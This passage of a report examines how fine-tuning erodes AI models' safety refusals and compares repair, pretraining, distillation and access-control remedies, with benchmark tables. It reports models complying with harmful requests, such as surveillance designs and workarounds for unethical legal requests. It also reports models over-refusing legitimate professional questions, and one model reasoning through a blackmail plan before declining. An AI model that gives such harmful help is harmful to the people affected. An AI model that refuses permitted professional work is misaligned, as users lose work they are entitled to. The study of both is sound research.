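Nine of the twelve repaired models refused harmful requests more often than the original instruct model did. This could be a real improvement, or the models might now refuse almost anything that sounds alarming. SafeTune includes an over-refusal test that could distinguish the two, but Seth and colleagues published no results from it.

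A method's success in its own paper was a poor guide to its performance in the wider comparison. Seven methods that act during training, including LISA and TAR, barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning, and their gains did not carry over between model families. SCRUB, a repair applied after training, reduced the mathematics score to zero. SafeGrad and SafeLoRA did much better, improving mathematics accuracy by about nine points over the unprotected model. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between the better methods mean little.

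The most useful case for a hospital is a Llama-3.2-3B model fine-tuned on 8,000 patient-doctor consultations. SafeMerge blends weights layer by layer, choosing layers by how well their changes match a safety subspace. HarmBench and AdvBench test how models respond to harmful requests, and MedMCQA consists of medical exam questions.

| Model | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
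| Original | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Task arithmetic, strength 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA, strength 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

SafeMerge took 4.3 seconds and recovered about half the loss on HarmBench and almost three-quarters of the loss on AdvBench. RESTA barely improved the result on one test and worsened it on the other, although it had worked reasonably well for Han and Takahashi. The strength at which a method is applied also matters a great deal. At full strength, task arithmetic cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and the MedMCQA score to 20.7%, which is worse than guessing among four options.

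SafeMerge may also make models refuse more ordinary requests, which this table doesn't measure. When Chhabra and colleagues applied it to their five models, refusals of ordinary Alpaca instructions rose by 11 to 19 points. They were testing it as a competitor to their own method, and on different models, but a team that uses SafeMerge should check whether these refusals increase.

A second case involved a model fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Fine-tuning lowered its refusal rate on general harmful requests only from 91.5% to 87.5%, and repair raised it to 93.5%. On prompts designed to elicit discriminatory lending advice, the share of replies that justified decisions by traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8% after fine-tuning and was still 91.7% after repair. These three percentages would fit a test of just 24 prompts, but even then, 22 bad replies after repair would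 be a serious failure in a model that had apparently regained its general refusals. Adding an adjustment to the model's activations during use reduced the share only to 83.3%.

### Can a repair separate refusal from ability?

SafeLoRA, SafeMerge and *RefusalGuard* all assume that a team can find the directions that matter for safety and treat them differently from the rest. Ponkshe and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. According to Seth and colleagues' summary, the paper found that the weight updates that affect safety and those that affect capability are not linearly separable. If so, projecting away the harmful part of an update will also remove some of the skill the model gained, and shielding the safety directions will limit what it can learn.

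Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, even from the weights, with almost no effect on knowledge. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, who studied the changes that training makes rather than a single edit aimed at one behaviour. A model could carry its refusal signal along a distinct direction even if domain training can't avoid disturbing the weights that produce it.

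Chhabra and colleagues' successful repair left domain accuracy almost unchanged, but it is poor evidence that safety occupies a small, separate region, because their subspace covered at least half of the available dimensions. The experiment with different values of $\lambda$ is more informative, because the task score fell gradually as the protection grew stronger. Safety and other abilities therefore seem to overlap partly. A modest correction can leave other abilities nearly intact, while a strong one damages them, as full-strength task arithmetic did in the medical model. Seth and colleagues similarly treat separability as something to test on each model rather than assume.

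### Safety learned in pretraining

Developers could also make refusal harder to lose by teaching safety during pretraining. Maini and colleagues did this with SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights. They rewrote moderately unsafe web pages to add context and warnings, and turned the worst pages into refusals and educational articles. SmolLM2, a counterpart of the same size, had ordinary pretraining.

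Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, compared the two models after the same instruction and safety training, then fine-tuned both on GSM8K for one epoch. They also tried to pass SafeLM's safety on to other models by using it as the teacher in on-policy distillation. In the table, harmful compliance is averaged over four tests, and general ability is averaged over four others, measured before the GSM8K fine-tuning.

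| Model | How it learned safety | Harmful compliance before mathematics | After | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM 1.7B | Pretraining, then ordinary safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| | Distillation from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary safety training | 0.6% | 18.7% | 51.3% |
| | Distillation from SafeLM | 1.7% | 11.6% | 51.1% |
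| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary safety training | 0.5% | 16.7% | 52.1% |
| | Distillation from SafeLM | 0.4% | 11.9% | 54.5% |

SafeLM kept almost all its refusals, but it was a much weaker model. It scored 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 5.3% on GSM8K, where SmolLM2 scored 31.8%. A model this limited might score well on safety partly because it can't write a useful harmful answer.

The distilled models make that explanation less likely to be complete. The distilled SmolLM2 had the same general ability as the ordinary one, but its harmful compliance rose by 5 points instead of nearly 12. Both the teacher and the method seem to matter. After the mathematics training, harmful compliance reached 15.8% with a teacher that had learned safety only after pretraining, and 15.5% when the student learned from replies that SafeLM had written. Both results are slightly worse than with ordinary safety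 training.

The benefit was smaller for the Llama models, which divide text into tokens differently from SafeLM, so the team had to match the two sets. On one of the four tests, the distilled 8-billion-parameter model complied slightly more often than the ordinary one (18% against 15%). The general-ability scores don't show whether all the models then learned the same amount of mathematics, and a model that learned less might also have forgotten less.

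SafeLM was the only safety-pretrained teacher in these language-model experiments, and mathematics was the only benign fine-tuning task. The distilled models started as base models and went through instruction and safety training along with the distillation, so the method suits a developer building an instruct model better than a hospital repairing one. Once harmful examples made up 20% of the fine-tuning data, the distilled SmolLM2 was no safer than the ordinary one, although SafeLM was still safer.

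## What if the domain calls for fewer refusals?

Perfect retention would keep the original model's refusals unchanged, but some of those refusals are mistakes in professional work. A doctor treating an overdose may ask how much of a painkiller is fatal, a defence lawyer may ask how an alleged money-laundering scheme worked, and a security analyst may ask what a piece of malware does. A general model may decline to answer any of these questions.

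The same model may also answer questions that it should decline. Suppose a financial adviser asks how to present only the profitable years in a performance report. The profession's code of conduct forbids misleading clients, but a model that helped would probably still pass a general safety test, because the request involves no weapons, drugs or hate speech. A specialised model may therefore need to refuse less than the original in some areas and more in others.

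### Safety as the professions define it

Codes of conduct for human professionals offer a starting point. MedSafetyBench (Tessa Han and colleagues, 2024) tests medical safety with requests written to violate professional principles. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to law and finance.

| Field | Code | Requests | Example of a request to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | CFA Institute's code and standards | 911 | Showing only the profitable years in a performance report |
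| Law | American Bar Association's model rules | 887 | Leaking a client's information to the press |
| Medicine | American Medical Association's principles | 837 | Withholding a test result from a patient |

Language models drafted 1,000 requests per field, each meant to break one rule. Three reviewers checked every request, and the team kept only those that all three judged to be violations. The reviewers had a degree and relevant coursework and had passed an ethics quiz, but they didn't need a professional licence.

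The team tested eight general models, nine specialised ones and two versions of Llama Guard. Two other language models scored each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the safest general models, while several specialised models, particularly those for law and finance, were the least safe. Legal models often treated an unethical request as a client's problem to solve and suggested workarounds.

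These results don't show that specialisation caused the failures, because the study didn't compare the specialised models with the models they came from. Several of them have only 7 billion weights and may never have refused much. Llama Guard's low harmfulness scores are also hard to interpret, since it is a classifier rather than a chat model.

A model that declined every request in TRIDENT might also refuse too much by a profession's own standards. One request is for a memo telling a legal team to be extra aggressive in cross-examination and unsettle the witnesses, which many trial lawyers would probably consider normal advocacy. Sometimes it is also better to explain the rules than to refuse. When asked about withholding a test result, Gemini explained that doctors generally can't do so, and TRIDENT counted this reply as safe.

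Hui and colleagues checked for over-refusal using 2,000 harmless prompts in each field. Every general and specialised model refused fewer than 1% of them. But the prompts came from existing tests of legal, financial and medical knowledge, and few of them resemble harmful requests. A hospital would still need to test a model on the difficult questions its own doctors ask.

### Uneven refusals before specialisation

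A general model's refusals also vary greatly by subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested five open-weight models of 12 to 70 billion parameters on 20 scenarios in each of seven areas. Each model received each request for harmful help three times. One of the five, Google's Gemma 3, then rated every reply on a scale of 1 to 5 for harmful guidance. On the main measure, a reply counted as compliant if it scored at least 3. The last column shows how much the compliance rate varied between topics within an area.

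| Area | Rated 3 or more | Rated 4 or more | Lowest and highest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 1.7% | 3.3–46.7% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 3.3% | 0–38.3% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 0.7% | 3.3–66.7% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 9.3% | 3.3–46.7% |
| Labour abuses | 49.7% | 5.7% | 0–84.4% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 21.7% | 36.7–86.7% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 56.7% | 73.3–93.3% |

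Labour had the widest range, because the models never helped exploit migrant workers but usually helped monitor employees. Differences between areas accounted for 36% of the variation in ratings, and differences between models for only 15%.

The models refused most often in areas with dedicated criminal laws and enforcement agencies. Bugaud treats this link as suggestive because the requests' wording also differed, and those about surveillance and scientific fraud more often sounded like ordinary engineering tasks. The choice of what counts as harmful also matters, because some workplace monitoring is legal and an IT department might reasonably want help with it.

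Five newer closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, complied much less often. Their average compliance rates were still highest for scientific fraud (16.4%) and surveillance (9.4%). Bugaud tested them through GitHub's Copilot tool, which may add its own instructions and filters, so the rates apply to the models as used in Copilot and may differ for the models alone.

None of these models had been specialised for the study, but the results show what behaviour full retention would preserve. Mistral Nemo, for example, provided surveillance designs in all 60 replies to requests for them. If a company specialised it without changing its behaviour, the model would have perfect retention and still refuse none of these requests.

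### Training on harmless versions of harmful requests

Safety training can teach a model to refuse harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents. Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model may also learn to refuse harmless requests about filing cabinets or retrieving documents. The paper calls these harmless cues refusal triggers. In database work, they could include ordinary commands such as "drop" and "execute".

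The team's remedy has three steps:

1. GPT-4o removes the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keeps the rest. The filing-cabinet request becomes one about retrieving documents legally.
2. The team checks that GPT-4o will answer the new version, and tries again if it won't.
3. Training pairs the harmful requests with refusals and the harmless versions with helpful answers.

The experiments started from models that other developers had altered to refuse very little. The table compares 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca. OR-Bench contains harmless requests that look harmful, and SORRY-Bench contains harmful ones. In the reinforcement learning runs, a rule-based reward replaced example answers.

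| Model and training | Harmless examples | SQL questions refused | OR-Bench refused | SORRY-Bench answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | – | 0.8% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3, SFT | Alpaca | 99.1% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| | Matched | 5.4% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Alpaca | 2.1% | 98.5% | 8.2% |
| | Matched | 1.3% | 57.1% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5, before training | – | 0.0% | 10.4% | 90.7% |
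| Qwen2.5, SFT | Alpaca | 74.1% | 99.6% | 0.5% |
| | Matched | 0.8% | 51.6% | 4.9% |

Compared with Alpaca, the matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal but raised harmful compliance by 4 to 7 points with SFT and by 17 points with reinforcement learning. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that teaching a model to answer harmless questions it used to refuse can make it answer harmful ones too.

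The Alpaca runs are an easy baseline to beat, because a model that refuses 99% of database questions is useless. Even with matched examples, the models refused more than half of the OR-Bench requests. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by searching for set phrases, the kind of scoring that misled Paramkusham. The idea is still practical for a domain team, which could pair each harmful example in its safety data with a similar question that its users ask.

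### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which in principle lets them work out whether an alarming request is really harmful. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) argue that the reasoning often just justifies a decision the model was going to make anyway. They trained a small model, SEAR-1.5B, to explore harmful interpretations of a request in its reasoning and then give a safe answer.

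For a harmful request, let $M(z)$ be a classifier's highest harmfulness score for the reasoning $z$, and $M(y)$ its highest score for the answer $y$. The two rewards are

$$r_{\text{reasoning}}=\min(M(z),\,0.3),\qquad r_{\text{answer}}=1-M(y)$$

If the reasoning scores 0.2 and the answer scores 0.05, the reward is 0.2 for the reasoning and 0.95 for the answer. The reasoning reward is capped at 0.3, so more extreme reasoning adds nothing beyond that. For harmless requests, the reward depends on whether the answer is helpful.

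Summing the two rewards and applying the total to the whole reply worked badly. The answers soon became about as safe as they could get, so training kept making the reasoning more harmful, and answers to harmless requests became less helpful. The final method therefore trains the reasoning and the answer separately, each on its own reward.

The main result combines two rates: $s$, the share of automated attacks the model resisted, and $c$, the share of harmless but alarming requests it answered. The combined score is

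$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2+c^2}{2}}$$

SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a version rewarded only for safe answers. The score combines the rate of answering harmless requests with the rate of resisting attacks, and the formula gives slightly higher scores to uneven results. Rates of 1.0 and 0.8 give 0.906, while two rates of 0.9 give 0.900. The score can't show whether harmful compliance rose or fell, but it does mean that at most 15% of attacks succeeded, because even if SEAR had answered every harmless request, it would need to resist at least 85% of attacks to score 0.930.

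In a more direct test, SEAR did not increase harmful compliance. When the researchers forced models to begin with harmful reasoning, SEAR's answers had an average safety score of 0.901 on one set of harmful requests, compared with 0.869 for the version trained only on safe answers. On a second set, the scores were 0.815 and 0.769.

SEAR's reasoning may be a drawback. In one example from Kim and Kumar, SEAR works through a blackmail plan before declining to help, so a company that shows users the model's reasoning would also show them the plan. The method also hasn't been shown to work on a model specialised for medicine, law or security.

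### Controlling access instead

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and limit who may use it without certain safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic describes the two as the same underlying model, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos. In September, Fable 5.1 became generally available, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

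The June versions show how such safeguards can work. Fable 5 automatically passed certain risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A security analyst would probably trigger them much more often than the average user.

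Access can also depend on the user's field. i-SCOOP, a technology site, reported in June that approved biology researchers would get a version with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. It also reported that Anthropic would keep all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, which could matter to a hospital that sends patient records.

Retraining a model to refuse less affects everyone who can use it, and may make it answer harmful requests as well as legitimate ones. Access control limits the change to approved people, and the operator can withdraw their access later. But it works only while the operator controls the model, so it can't protect a model whose weights are public. Legitimate users who don't qualify also still get unnecessary refusals. And approved users can misuse the model, as when a doctor asks for help misleading a patient.

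An organisation that runs its own model can combine the two approaches. A hospital could keep the original refusals in its chatbot for patients and, for doctors who log in, add a LoRA adapter trained to answer questions about dangerous doses. Both versions could share one copy of the original weights.

### What fine-tuning services check

Some companies that offer fine-tuning check a customer's model before releasing it. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, but existing customers can still train models for the coming months and can use finished ones until OpenAI retires their base models.

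According to Microsoft's documentation from March 2025, the company first screens the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, it tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

Screening training data can block legitimate specialisation. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) asked for help after Microsoft's service rejected an organisation's training data for violent content. The organisation considered those examples essential for the classifier it was building. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to change the content filters on its deployed models, but that approval didn't cover training data.

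In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief, Qi and colleagues warned that screening also misses harmless data that weaken refusal. Testing the finished model is more useful, but the result can be unreliable. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reports that fine-tuning on the same dataset with the same settings first produced a model that passed and later one that failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem.

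Passing these checks doesn't make a model suitable for a profession. The categories in Microsoft's sample rejection message are hate and fairness, self-harm, and violence, none of which would cover a misleading performance report. A company that downloads a model and trains it on its own machines gets these checks only if it arranges them.

### When EU guidance treats a modifier as a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes such a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, the documentation duties cover only the changes and the new training data. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach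 their duties.

Very few specialised models would reach that threshold. When a team trains all of a model's weights, compute is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. A third of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens is almost 2 trillion, about 80 times as much text as Nvidia used for ChipNeMo.

The compute threshold is also a poor guide to whether a model has lost its refusals. Guo and colleagues removed most of a Llama model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples, which took a negligible fraction of its original training compute. But compute is only an indicator. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes the main test as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It is unclear whether losing refusals alone could meet that test.

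The European Commission notes that its guidance isn't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidance also doesn't cover other EU laws, so a hospital that falls below the compute threshold could still have duties under medical or data-protection law. The hospital may also have to do more of its own testing, because the Act exempts some open-source developers from giving companies that build on their models documentation of what those models can and can't do.
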